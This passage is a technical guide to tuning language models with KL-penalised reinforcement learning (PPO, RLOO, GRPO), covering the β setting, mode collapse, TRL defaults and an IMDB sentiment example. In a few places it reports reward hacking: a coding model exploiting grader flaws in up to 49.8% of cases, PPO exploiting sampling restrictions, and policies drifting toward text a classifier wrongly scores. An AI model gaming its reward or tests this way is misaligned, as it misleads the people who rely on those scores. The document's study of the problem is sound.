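For a 90% success rate, the KL penalty coefficient β must be 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate μ, which is easy to interpret, estimating the reference model's success rate A from a batch of its output, and calculating β from the two.

Ziegler and colleagues had a different problem with fixed values. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let the program adjust β after each update:

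e_t = clip((KL(π_t, ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

The first line calculates how far the current KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and "clip" limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. With a current KL of 15, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). One noisy batch therefore has little effect, but 35 increases of 2% double β, and a run of 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 has almost 2,000 updates.

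The KL targets were 8 nats in a test with the automatic sentiment score, 10 nats for sentiment as judged by people, and 6 nats for vivid description. Dymetman also showed that restricting the reference model to a set of texts that it would write with probability A, and changing nothing else, produces a KL of −log A. If half of the model's reviews were positive, restricting it to positive reviews would produce a KL of only 0.69 nats. A KL of 10 nats is as large a change as keeping one continuation in 22,000.

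A target KL also removes the dependence on the scale of the reward, because β adjusts to compensate if someone doubles every score. But it limits only the size of the change, so a model that has drifted ten nats from the original can be writing more cheerful plots or repeating phrases that the classifier wrongly scores as positive.

Errors in the reward are a reason not to set β too low. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error in a text's reward multiplies that text's weight in the best policy by e^(error/β). If the reward model scores a text 1 point too high, the text's weight is 2.7 times too large at β = 1 and 148 times too large at β = 0.2.

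It is also possible to change the strength of the tuning afterwards. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, build on an earlier method that runs the reference model and the tuned model side by side and mixes their outputs at each token, before these become probabilities:

mixed output = λ × (tuned model) + (1 − λ) × (reference model).

This approximates a model trained with a coefficient of β/λ, so λ = 2 imitates half the penalty and λ = 0.5 twice as much. Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory, so Zhu and colleagues train a single model to reproduce the mixture. They tried it on a mathematics model whose answers had become 34% shorter after tuning. Changing λ adjusted the reduction as intended, to 17% at λ = 0.5 and 42% at λ = 2.

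### How close training gets to the optimum

In their 2019 experiment with the Amazon sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They knew the reward function exactly, so they could compare PPO with the best possible policy. To estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, they drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β).

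The resulting frontier rises with KL because a policy that may move further from the reference model can reach a higher reward, but its text also becomes less natural. After 2 million continuations, the number used in Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, PPO was still well below the frontier. Longer training largely closed the gap. The policies' reward continued to rise at higher divergences, but computing the optimum there was impractical. At 10 nats, the texts that most affect the estimate are so rare in the reference model's output that it would require a huge number of samples.

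Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, put the frontier on a firmer footing with an exact formula. For the best policy, the gain in average reward over the reference model is

β × [KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*)].

In the toy case at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.93 and 0.86. Their sum, 1.79, equals the rise in average reward from −0.20 to 1.59. When the drift is small, the formula implies that the rise in reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL, which helps explain the pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. However, the formula describes the best policies, not the path a training run takes.

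They then compared algorithms with this limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. PPO and GRPO stayed far below the limit at every KL, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N, which generates N answers with the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to it throughout. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural weakness in current reinforcement learning methods. The 2019 result suggests that longer training would close some of the gap on a small task, but it isn't clear how much it would close on larger ones. Whatever the cause, the formula for π* gives the target of training but is a poor predictor of where a given run will stop.

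### Collapse despite the penalty

Recent theory shows that collapse can happen even with the penalty, which is often presented as the cure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the target itself. With a weak penalty, or with several texts that earn equal rewards, the best policy tends to concentrate its probability. By the formula for π*, if A and C in the toy case both had a reward of 2.5, A would remain six times as likely as C at every β, because it is six times as likely under the reference model. The penalty never makes a rare text more likely than a common one with the same reward. When rewards differ even slightly, a low β exaggerates the difference.

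Dymetman describes a second way training can end in repetition, which comes from the limits of the network. When acceptable texts earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, lowering β brings π* closer to the reference model restricted to acceptable texts. That distribution would be an excellent result, but many networks can't represent it, while any network can learn to repeat one acceptable text. As β falls, even a small gain in the success rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training leads the network to repeat one text.

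His demonstration is small enough to calculate exactly. The texts are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is acceptable if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so its choice of last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal distribution would have given about half its probability to the six acceptable sequences with a different middle token, which the policy almost never produced.

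Dymetman also tried a policy that conditioned on both earlier tokens and so could represent the ideal. It still collapsed when training started at a low β, but much less when training started from the solution for a moderate β. This is only a toy example, but it suggests that lowering β gradually is safer than starting low.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. The penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference model.

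### Whether to keep the penalty, and in what form

Many recent projects drop the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without it. Much of this research trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, where the penalty can discourage solutions that the reference model would rarely find.

Other results, however, support keeping a KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output variety declines continuously without one. With the penalty, the model keeps some variety but has lower training accuracy, a tradeoff that is worthwhile only if the original model is already capable. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) acknowledges that the penalty limits progress but calls removing it "often unwise", because training without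 any constraint often leads to incoherent text.

A stronger KL penalty can keep a model from exploiting a bad reward, but it can also limit what the model learns. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model trained without regularisation exploited flaws in its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. Raising the penalty suppressed this, but largely by stopping the model from learning, as its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

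The case for penalizing departures from the original model is stronger for sentiment and toxicity than for mathematics, because a sentiment classifier may give nonsense the maximum score, while nonsense is unlikely to pass a check of a mathematical answer. In sentiment and toxicity tuning, the penalty is usually the only part of the objective that favors fluent, relevant text.

How the program applies the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimates of the KL divergence, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss, the quantity the training program differentiates. One estimate is the log ratio, log(π/ρ). The other is u − 1 − log u, where u = ρ/π for each token. This second estimate is never negative and is usually less noisy.

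| Estimate | Place | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Stable, best scores |
| Log ratio | Loss | Unstable |
| u − 1 − log u | Reward | Partial or complete collapse |
| u − 1 − log u | Loss | Stable, lower scores |

When the policy trains on its own fresh samples, only the log ratio in the reward, the form Ziegler and colleagues chose in 2019, gives the correct gradient on average. In the loss, the log ratio has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without any penalty. Tang and Munos had already warned of such mistakes in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). The fourth option is common in GRPO, but with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.05, the log ratio in the reward beat it by about 6% on mathematics, the subject of the training, and by 19% on college science questions. Shah and colleagues also found that lower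 values of β gave higher mathematics scores, but that a penalty could steady training when the samples came from an out-of-date copy of the policy.

Researchers agree less about which direction of the divergence to use. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual reverse penalty, or with none, lost variety and forgot earlier skills. On unfamiliar types of problem, models trained with the reverse penalty could solve only about 85% of what they could solve before. A forward penalty, KL(ρ‖π), did better because it discourages the model from abandoning text that the reference model would write. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds the opposite on mathematics with a smaller model, probably because the forward penalty kept the output too random. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that neither direction is inherently better at preserving variety, since the result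 also depends on the reward, the reference model and β. None of these comparisons used a sentiment or toxicity reward.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own weights. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the original model. That may suit a model that has to learn new ways of reasoning, but it fits poorly when the original model is the only standard of fluent English.

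## Updating the model from sampled text

Once a continuation has a penalised reward, an algorithm uses it to update the policy's weights. Every common method raises or lowers the continuation's probability according to how its reward compares with the policy's expected reward for that prompt. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how much one batch of samples can change the policy.

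### REINFORCE and its baseline

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, moves the weights in the direction

average of (R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x).

R(x, y) is the penalised reward for continuation y of prompt x, and b is a number called the baseline. The last factor, ∇ log π(y|x), is the change in the weights that would raise the log probability of y fastest. The average is over texts sampled from the policy. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training therefore directly lowers the probability of a bad text only when the policy samples it.

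On average, the baseline has no effect on the update. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can't make every text more likely, and a constant added to every reward cancels out. But the baseline has a large effect on how noisy the update is. Suppose the policy can write only two continuations, "fun to watch" and "fine", each half the time, and a single weight decides between them. A small increase in the weight raises the log probability of "fun to watch" by half that increase and lowers the log probability of "fine" by the same amount.

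| Sampled text | Reward | Push on the weight, b = 0 | Push on the weight, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fun to watch" | 2.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| "fine" | 1.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Average | 2.0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, every sample of "fine" pushes the weight in the wrong direction because its reward is positive. The updates are correct only when averaged over many samples. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes each sample push the weight in the right direction. Real policies can write far more than two texts, so some noise always remains.

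The baseline should also depend on the prompt. Continuations of an abusive prompt tend to score badly whatever the policy does, so a single average over all prompts would discourage even an unusually mild continuation of one. The two usual ways to estimate a baseline for each prompt are to train a network to predict the reward, as PPO does, and to sample several continuations of the same prompt and compare their rewards, as leave-one-out and GRPO do.

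### One PPO update in numbers

PPO makes its predictions with a value head, a small extra layer that takes the policy's internal state at each token and outputs one number, the predicted total reward from there on. Some programs use a separate network instead. Suppose the policy continues "This movie was really" with "fun to watch", the classifier's logit is 2.5, and β is 0.2.

The program first stores the probability that the policy gave each token when it wrote the text. This snapshot is π_old. The reference model ρ then computes its own probabilities for the same tokens. The log ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so the program can charge the KL penalty token by token. The reward for the t-th token, y_t, is

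r_t = −β log(π_old(y_t) / ρ(y_t)), plus the classifier's score if y_t is the last token.

Each probability here is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Next, the program works backwards from the last token to calculate

δ_t = r_t + γ V_(t+1) − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλ A_(t+1).

V_t is the value head's prediction just before token t, and both V and A are zero after the end of the text. The surprise δ_t measures how much better the outlook is after the token than before. The advantage A_t is the sum of this surprise and the later ones, which are given less weight the later they come. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, while λ reduces only the weight of later surprises. This method is called generalised advantage estimation. The table uses the common settings γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

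| | "fun" | "to" | "watch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Classifier's score | | | 2.50 |
| Reward r_t | −0.18 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Predicted value V_t | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Surprise δ_t | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Advantage A_t | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Plain REINFORCE would give all three tokens the same credit, the total reward of about 2.2 minus the baseline. PPO gives "fun" twice as much credit as "to" because the value head's prediction rose from 1.00 to 1.80 after "fun". The token "to" barely changed the prediction, and most of its advantage comes from the better-than-predicted result at "watch". Programs usually then standardise the advantages across the batch, a step the example omits.

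Finally, the program takes several gradient steps on the same batch to increase PPO's clipped objective, the average over all tokens of

min(w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t), where w_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t).

The ratio w_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. "Clip" limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the clip range ε is usually 0.2. At the first step every ratio is 1, and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step with A_t in place of the reward. If later steps raise the probability of "fun" from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio becomes 1.3, and the objective takes the smaller of 1.3 × 1.17 = 1.52 and 1.2 × 1.17 = 1.40. Raising the probability further doesn't change that value, so "fun" no longer influences the update.

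A token with a negative advantage stops influencing the update once its probability has fallen by 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values, the update still corrects a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 30% more likely, the objective uses the unclipped −1.3 instead of the clipped −1.2, so the next step still lowers the token's probability.

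Updates for other tokens can still push the probability of "fun" above 0.12, so the clip is not a hard limit. It also limits only the change per batch. Ten batches at the limit would make a token about six times as likely, so PPO still needs the KL penalty to limit the total change.

During the same steps, the program trains the value head to predict A_t + V_t, here 2.17, 2.38 and 2.41. Then it discards the batch and samples new text from the updated policy.

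### What each setting does

| Setting | Common values | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 to 1,024 | Noisy updates | Few updates for the same amount of text |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.000014 | Little change by the end of the run | Sudden jumps, often followed by broken text |
| PPO epochs | 1 to 4 | Less learning from each sample | Overfitting to samples from an outdated policy |
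| Clip range ε | 0.2 | Slow learning | One lucky batch can change the policy drastically |
| Discount γ | 1 | Early tokens get too little credit | Not applicable |
| λ | 0.95 | Too much trust in the value head | Noisy advantages |

The batch size is the number of continuations the program collects before each update. Hugging Face's current PPO program defaults to 8 per graphics card. On one card, the average reward in a batch is then about 11 times noisier than in the batches of 1,024 that Ziegler and colleagues used, because noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Anyone who keeps this default can expect an erratic reward curve.

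The learning rate scales each change to the weights. Ziegler and colleagues used 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for sentiment and half that for summarisation, and Hugging Face's PPO default is 3 × 10⁻⁶. The best warning sign that the rate is too high is an average ratio w_t far from 1. The program logs this average, and according to Hugging Face's documentation, values such as 2 or 0.1 are evidence that the updates are too drastic.

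A PPO epoch is one pass over a batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes without splitting the batch, so each set of 1,024 continuations gave four gradient steps. Reusing text saves time because generating it is usually the slowest part of training. But the later steps use text that the current policy might no longer write, and clipping is meant to make this safer. With only one gradient step per batch, the probability ratio stays at 1 and the clipping range ε has no effect.

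Published clip ranges differ far more than the table suggests. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, the GRPO settings for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 include ε = 10, so clipping has no effect until a token has become 11 times as likely. DAPO, another recipe for reasoning models, keeps the lower limit at 0.2 but raises the upper one to 0.28. Because the limits are relative, rare tokens get the smallest absolute increases. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 can reach only 0.0012, while one at 0.5 can reach 0.6.

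The only large reward arrives at the end and applies to the whole text, so it doesn't suit a discount below 1, which makes sense when later rewards matter less. At γ = 0.95, the first of 24 tokens would get only 31% of the credit for the final score. A discount would also favour ending early whenever the policy can choose the length and the expected score is positive.

With λ = 0.95, a surprise at the 24th token also counts for only 31% of its size in the first token's advantage, but this does less harm. If the value head is accurate, its predictions already reflect the early tokens' effect on the outcome. At λ = 1, the advantage of "fun" would be 1.22, the actual total minus the prediction. This doesn't depend on the later predictions, but it varies with whatever the policy wrote next. At λ = 0, the advantage would be just the surprise, 0.62. Early in training, the value head's predictions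 are close to random, so a low λ would make the advantages inaccurate.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same text gets slightly different probabilities each time the model processes it. Ratios can therefore move away from 1 before any learning has happened. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off for policy training. GPT-2's standard configuration includes 10% dropout, and Hugging Face's leave-one-out and GRPO programs leave it on unless the user disables it.

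### Using other samples as the baseline

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples K continuations of each prompt. The baseline for each continuation is the average reward of the other K − 1, so RLOO needs no value head. With two samples, the advantage of each is its reward minus the other's.

Leaving a sample out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that sample, so the update is correct on average. In practice, this differs little from subtracting the mean of the whole group. Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, the documentation of another training library, shows that with K samples, the leave-one-out advantage is the difference between the reward and the group mean, multiplied by K/(K − 1). With four samples, the only difference is that every advantage is a third larger.

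GRPO also subtracts the group mean, but then divides by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the two methods on two prompts with four continuations each.

| | Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 2.00, 0.67, −0.67, −2.00 | 1.16, 0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |
| Prompt 2 | 2.23, 2.22, 2.21, 2.20 | 0.02, 0.007, −0.007, −0.02 | 1.16, 0.39, −0.39, −1.16 |

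The second prompt has almost no influence under RLOO, which seems right because its four continuations are about equally good, but under GRPO it has as much influence as the first. This makes GRPO a poor fit for toxicity training. After most harmless prompts, all the continuations are inoffensive and their scores differ mainly because of classifier noise, yet GRPO gives this noise the same weight as a real difference between a polite continuation and an abusive one.

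The problem is known from mathematics training. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes two remedies from recent papers: skipping the division or using the standard deviation of the entire batch. Either would suit a sentiment or toxicity reward better than the default. GRPO's original formula also averages over the tokens of each continuation separately, which favours short texts when the advantage is positive and long ones when it is negative. Hugging Face's default now divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. This length bias disappears if all continuations have the same length.

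The two methods also apply the KL penalty differently. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* includes it in the reward, which worked best in Shah and colleagues' comparison. GRPO puts a separate KL term in the loss and doesn't divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards. The same β is therefore a relatively stronger penalty for prompts whose rewards are further apart, so a value that worked in PPO or RLOO doesn't carry over to GRPO.

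RLOO usually treats the whole continuation as one action, as Hugging Face's older documentation explains, whereas PPO treats each token as a separate action. So if a program takes several steps per batch, the clip applies to the probability ratio for the whole text. If twenty tokens each become 1% more likely, the text becomes 22% more likely, which is past the usual limit.

### Whether PPO's extra parts help

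The little direct evidence on these tasks suggests that the value head adds nothing. Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier's non-toxic logit as the reward. This limit let them calculate the total probability of a listed bad word, usually a swear word, instead of estimating it from samples. PPO and RLOO both lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress, and they reached nearly the same average reward.

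They also report similar performance for the two methods in their larger experiments, with a 135-million-parameter model generating up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model generating up to 100. PPO made only one pass over each batch in all of these experiments, so the clip never took effect. The experiments therefore compare a learned value estimate with a leave-one-out average, but they don't test whether clipping and reusing batches help. The value head is also mainly useful for dividing credit between tokens, and a two-token text leaves little credit to divide.

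*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024), the basis for Hugging Face's RLOO program, argues that most of the problems PPO was designed to solve are less of a concern when tuning language models on human preferences, and reports that simpler REINFORCE variants did better than PPO. The same is plausible for sentiment and toxicity, where the policy starts out fluent, the texts are short and each text gets a single score at the end.

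Hugging Face's test of its PPO program shows that PPO can work, but not that PPO's extra parts are necessary. Hugging Face trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's summaries 64.7% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 33.0% before.

The value head is more useful when rewards arrive before the end of the text, as in Wu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence toxicity scores. Token-level advantages can credit the sentence that caused a change in toxicity, while an RLOO program that treats the text as one action would add the scores together and lose their timing. For a single score on a short text, RLOO is probably the better starting point because it removes the value head, whose training can be unsteady, as Fu and colleagues found. The memory this saves hardly matters with GPT-2. RLOO needs at least two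 samples per prompt, but 20-token continuations take little compute to generate.

### What current versions of TRL offer

Many tutorials for the movie-review task use an interface from Hugging Face's *TRL* that no longer exists. In the library's early readme, the user writes a loop that generates continuations, scores them with any function, and passes the prompts, continuations and rewards to the `step` method, which performs one PPO update. The value head is an extra output on the policy itself.

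Version 0.12 replaced that class with a rewritten one of the same name, `PPOTrainer`. The new class takes a dataset, a reward model and a separate value model, and runs the whole loop with one call to `train()`. Old scripts that call `step` therefore fail on current versions. To reproduce an old tutorial exactly, one can install version 0.11.4, the last release before the change.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) places RLOO and GRPO in the library's stable core and PPO in its experimental part, where Hugging Face warns that anything may change or disappear in any release without notice. PPO is therefore no longer the obvious choice for new work in this library. The table lists defaults from the 2026 documentation.

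| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Experimental | Stable | Stable |
| Expected reward from | Value model | Other samples | Group mean |
| Samples per prompt | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Longest continuation, in tokens | 53 | 512 | 256 |

The riskiest of these defaults is GRPO's β of 0, which suits mathematics better than sentiment or toxicity. With β at 0, the program doesn't load a reference model, so anyone who moves an old PPO script to GRPO needs to set β explicitly. The default length limits for RLOO and GRPO are also too high for these tasks, which usually need a few dozen tokens at most.

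RLOO and GRPO accept an ordinary Python function as the reward, which restores much of the old interface's flexibility. The function receives the prompts and continuations separately and returns one number for each continuation, so the user can decide whether to score the prompt as well and whether to return a logit, a probability or something else. Passing a classifier's name instead is less suitable here because the program then loads the classifier with a single output, and the movie-review classifier has two.

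Scripts for the older RLOO program also need changes, because version 0.22 renamed most of its settings (`kl_coef` became `beta`, `cliprange` became `epsilon`, and `num_ppo_epochs` became `num_iterations`) and removed the built-in penalty for texts without an end-of-text token. A custom reward function can replace that penalty.

Hugging Face also plans automatic warnings for common failures, such as nearly identical rewards within a group or ratios that often fall outside the clip range. The RLOO and GRPO programs already log the figures needed for these warnings, including the spread of rewards and the share of ratios outside that range. They log the KL divergence only when β is above zero, so a GRPO run with default settings does not directly measure how far the policy has drifted.

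## A worked run for positive sentiment, and the same task with human judges

Hugging Face's movie-review example combines a classifier's logit, a KL penalty and PPO in one short program. The prompts come from the 24,895 reviews in IMDB's training half that have more than 200 characters. The program keeps the first 2 to 7 tokens of each review, and the policy adds 4 to 15 more. Hugging Face sets the upper limits at 8 and 16, but the Python function that draws the lengths never returns the upper limit.

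| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy and reference model | Small GPT-2, after one pass over IMDB reviews |
| Reward | Raw positive logit for prompt and continuation together |
| Reward model | DistilBERT, a compact text classifier, trained on IMDB |
| Continuations per batch | 256 |
| Batches | 79 |
| PPO passes over each batch | 4 |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Initial β | 0.2 |
| KL target | 6 nats |
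| Time | About two hours on one V100 graphics card |

The 79 batches contain about 20,000 continuations, so no review comes up twice. Hugging Face took the learning rate and the four passes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose runs were 100 times longer.

The script also turns off the usual sampling restrictions that stop a model from drawing very unlikely tokens. The KL penalty measures drift correctly only if the policy samples tokens with the same probabilities that the penalty uses. Otherwise, the estimate can turn negative, which makes the penalty a bonus. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* mentions that PPO exploited such restrictions during the library's development, and that plots of the log probabilities helped find the problem.

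### Why the run missed its KL target

Hugging Face notes that the KL divergence has probably not settled at 6 nats by the end of the run, and suggests training for longer or starting with a higher β. The rule that adjusts β explains why. After each batch, the program multiplies β by

1 + clip(KL / 6 − 1, −0.2, 0.2) × 256 / 10,000.

The 10,000 is a setting called the horizon. β can change by at most 0.2 × 0.0256, or about 0.5%, per batch. Over 79 batches, it stays between 0.13 and 0.30, whatever the policy does.

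These are the library's defaults, as Hugging Face's *Trainer* shows, and the horizon is the same as in OpenAI's original code. OpenAI's batches of 1,024 allowed β to change by 2% per batch, so the two programs adjust it equally fast per continuation. But β could change by many orders of magnitude over OpenAI's 2 million continuations, while over 20,000 it could rise by at most 50%.

At first, the rule moves β in the wrong direction. The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so the KL is 0, which the program treats as too little drift. It lowers β after every batch until the KL passes the target of 6, then starts to raise it. Doubling β from that point would take 136 more batches, which is more than the whole run contains. Hugging Face's advice to start with a higher β makes sense only if the KL ended above the target.

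So the penalty in this example is nearly constant, and someone repeating the run could just as well try a few fixed values of β and compare the final KL. The target of six nats is also loose for such short texts. The average continuation has 9.5 tokens, which allows 0.63 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues' target for human-judged sentiment was 10 nats over 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token.

### Scores and samples

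After training, Hugging Face drew 16 prompts at random, had both the untuned and the tuned model continue each one, and scored the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.157 | 1.686 |
| Median reward | −0.547 | 2.480 |

This classifier's log odds are about twice its raw logit, so the median review's probability of being positive rose from roughly 25% to more than 99%. The mean rose less because some continuations still scored poorly. At least eight of the 16 must have scored 2.48 or more, so the other eight averaged less than 0.9.

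The comparison uses only sixteen prompts. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 2, which is plausible for a logit that is usually near −2.5 or 2.5, the standard error of the rise is about 0.7. The rise of 1.53 is a little over two standard errors, so training probably raised the reward, but the true gain could be far smaller or nearly twice as large. The prompts also come from the same reviews as the training prompts, and the scores come from the classifier that supplied the reward, so the comparison can't show whether a reader would find the new reviews more positive.

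The model card for Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-pos*, which was trained in an earlier run of 100 batches, shows three pairs of truncated continuations with their rewards.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite… (3.30) | film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder… (4.16) |
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write language as in w… (−1.90) | and I hereby recommend this film. I am really… (4.16) |
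| I's a big struggle | to see anyone who acts in that way. by Jim Th… (−1.60) | , but overall I'm happy with the changes even … (2.65) |

All three tuned continuations are plainly positive, and two of them now talk about a film. The third prompt sounds like a complaint, but the policy makes the text positive by adding "but overall I'm happy". The score follows the meaning only loosely. In the first row, a remark about heavy Victorian architecture, which is hardly praise, scored higher than the sentence where the reviewer says they are happy.

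*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) repeats the experiment with GPT-2, a DistilBERT classifier and prompts held out from training. The average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. This shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but the scores still came from the same kind of classifier as the reward.

### What a benchmark adds

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) gives the most informative figures for this task, which is part of its benchmark. GPT-2 had to continue partial reviews as positively as possible, even when they began negatively. A DistilBERT classifier trained on all the IMDB training labels scored sentiment from 0 to 1, and GPT-2 measured perplexity.

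| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary training on reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| Ordinary training, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| PPO, reward classifier trained on 10% of the labels | 0.598 | 35.9 |
| PPO with no discount (γ = 1) | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| PPO with no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

With the penalty, PPO raises sentiment only modestly. Most of the possible gain appears only without the penalty, and the text then becomes much less natural. A sentiment score therefore means little without a measure of drift or fluency. The 0.80 in the 2024 experiment and the 0.60 here may differ largely because of how strongly each penalty constrained the policy.

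The row with 10% of the labels is the only one in which the reward and the test score come from different classifiers. The result is almost the same as with the full classifier, which suggests that the policy wasn't just exploiting quirks of one network. This evidence is limited, because two classifiers of the same design trained on overlapping labels probably share many errors. Ramamurthy and colleagues were more interested in the effort of collecting labels. PPO with a learned reward did better than ordinary training that used five times as much data, and labeling a review as positive takes far less work than writing one.

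Ramamurthy and colleagues found that γ = 0.95 kept the text more natural than the usual γ = 1, with slightly less positive sentiment, and they recommend it. But a discount shrinks the share of the final score that reaches the early tokens, while the KL penalty on each of those tokens keeps its full weight. Discounting may therefore act much like a higher β. Separating the two effects would require a comparison at equal KL.

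Ramamurthy and colleagues also paid crowd workers to rate the texts for quality and fluency, with three raters per text. On the movie reviews, the raters scored texts from reinforcement learning above those from ordinary training, as the automatic scores did. So a higher classifier score can reflect a difference that people notice when the classifier has learned from the same kind of text that the policy writes.

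### One model, several sentiments

A small change to the program lets the user choose the sentiment of the model's text. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-ctrl* describes a run of 200 batches in which the program put "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" before each prompt and changed the reward to match. After "[negative]", a hostile review gets a high reward. After "[neutral]", the reward needs to peak where the logit is near zero, as in 4 − 2 × |logit|, for example. The model card shows these continuations, again cut short, with their rewards.

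| Prompt | [negative] | [neutral] | [positive] |
|---|---|---|---|
| I watched this movie when | it was released and was awful… (3.13) | it was released and it was the first movie I … (−1.35) | I was younger it was wonderful. The new play … (4.23) |
| I can remember seeing this | movie in 2008, and I was so disappointed… (3.43) | in support groups, which I think was not as i… (0.21) | movie, and it is one of my favorite movies ev… (4.17) |
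| This 1970 hit film has | little resonance. This movie is bad, not only… (4.24) | a bit of Rocket power.783287. It can be easil… (0.85) | the best formula for comedy and is't just jus… (4.21) |

The positive and negative tags work well in these samples, but the neutral tag gets much lower rewards. The likely cause is the classifier, which was trained only on reviews labelled positive or negative. A logit near zero means that it favours neither label, which happens with nonsense as well as with balanced prose. The highest neutral reward in the table went to the sentence about "Rocket power.783287", while an ordinary neutral sentence, in the first row, got the lowest.

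*dFlowGRPO* describes a modern version of the same idea. Each prompt consists of a tag asking for a positive or negative review, followed by the first 32 tokens of a real review. The model adds another 32 tokens, and the classifier scores only those. The tag and the opening can disagree, so the model has to be able to change a review's sentiment partway through. After 1,000 training steps, the share of test-review continuations with the requested sentiment had risen from 60% to 99%.

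The average reward in that experiment was 1.987 out of a possible 2. The classifier's probability contributes at most 1, so the other part of the reward, the share of distinct words, must have averaged at least 0.987. That means fewer than one repeated word for every two texts. Ordinary English usually repeats "the" or "and" within 32 tokens, so the term meant to prevent stuttering seems to have made the model avoid repetition more than good prose requires.

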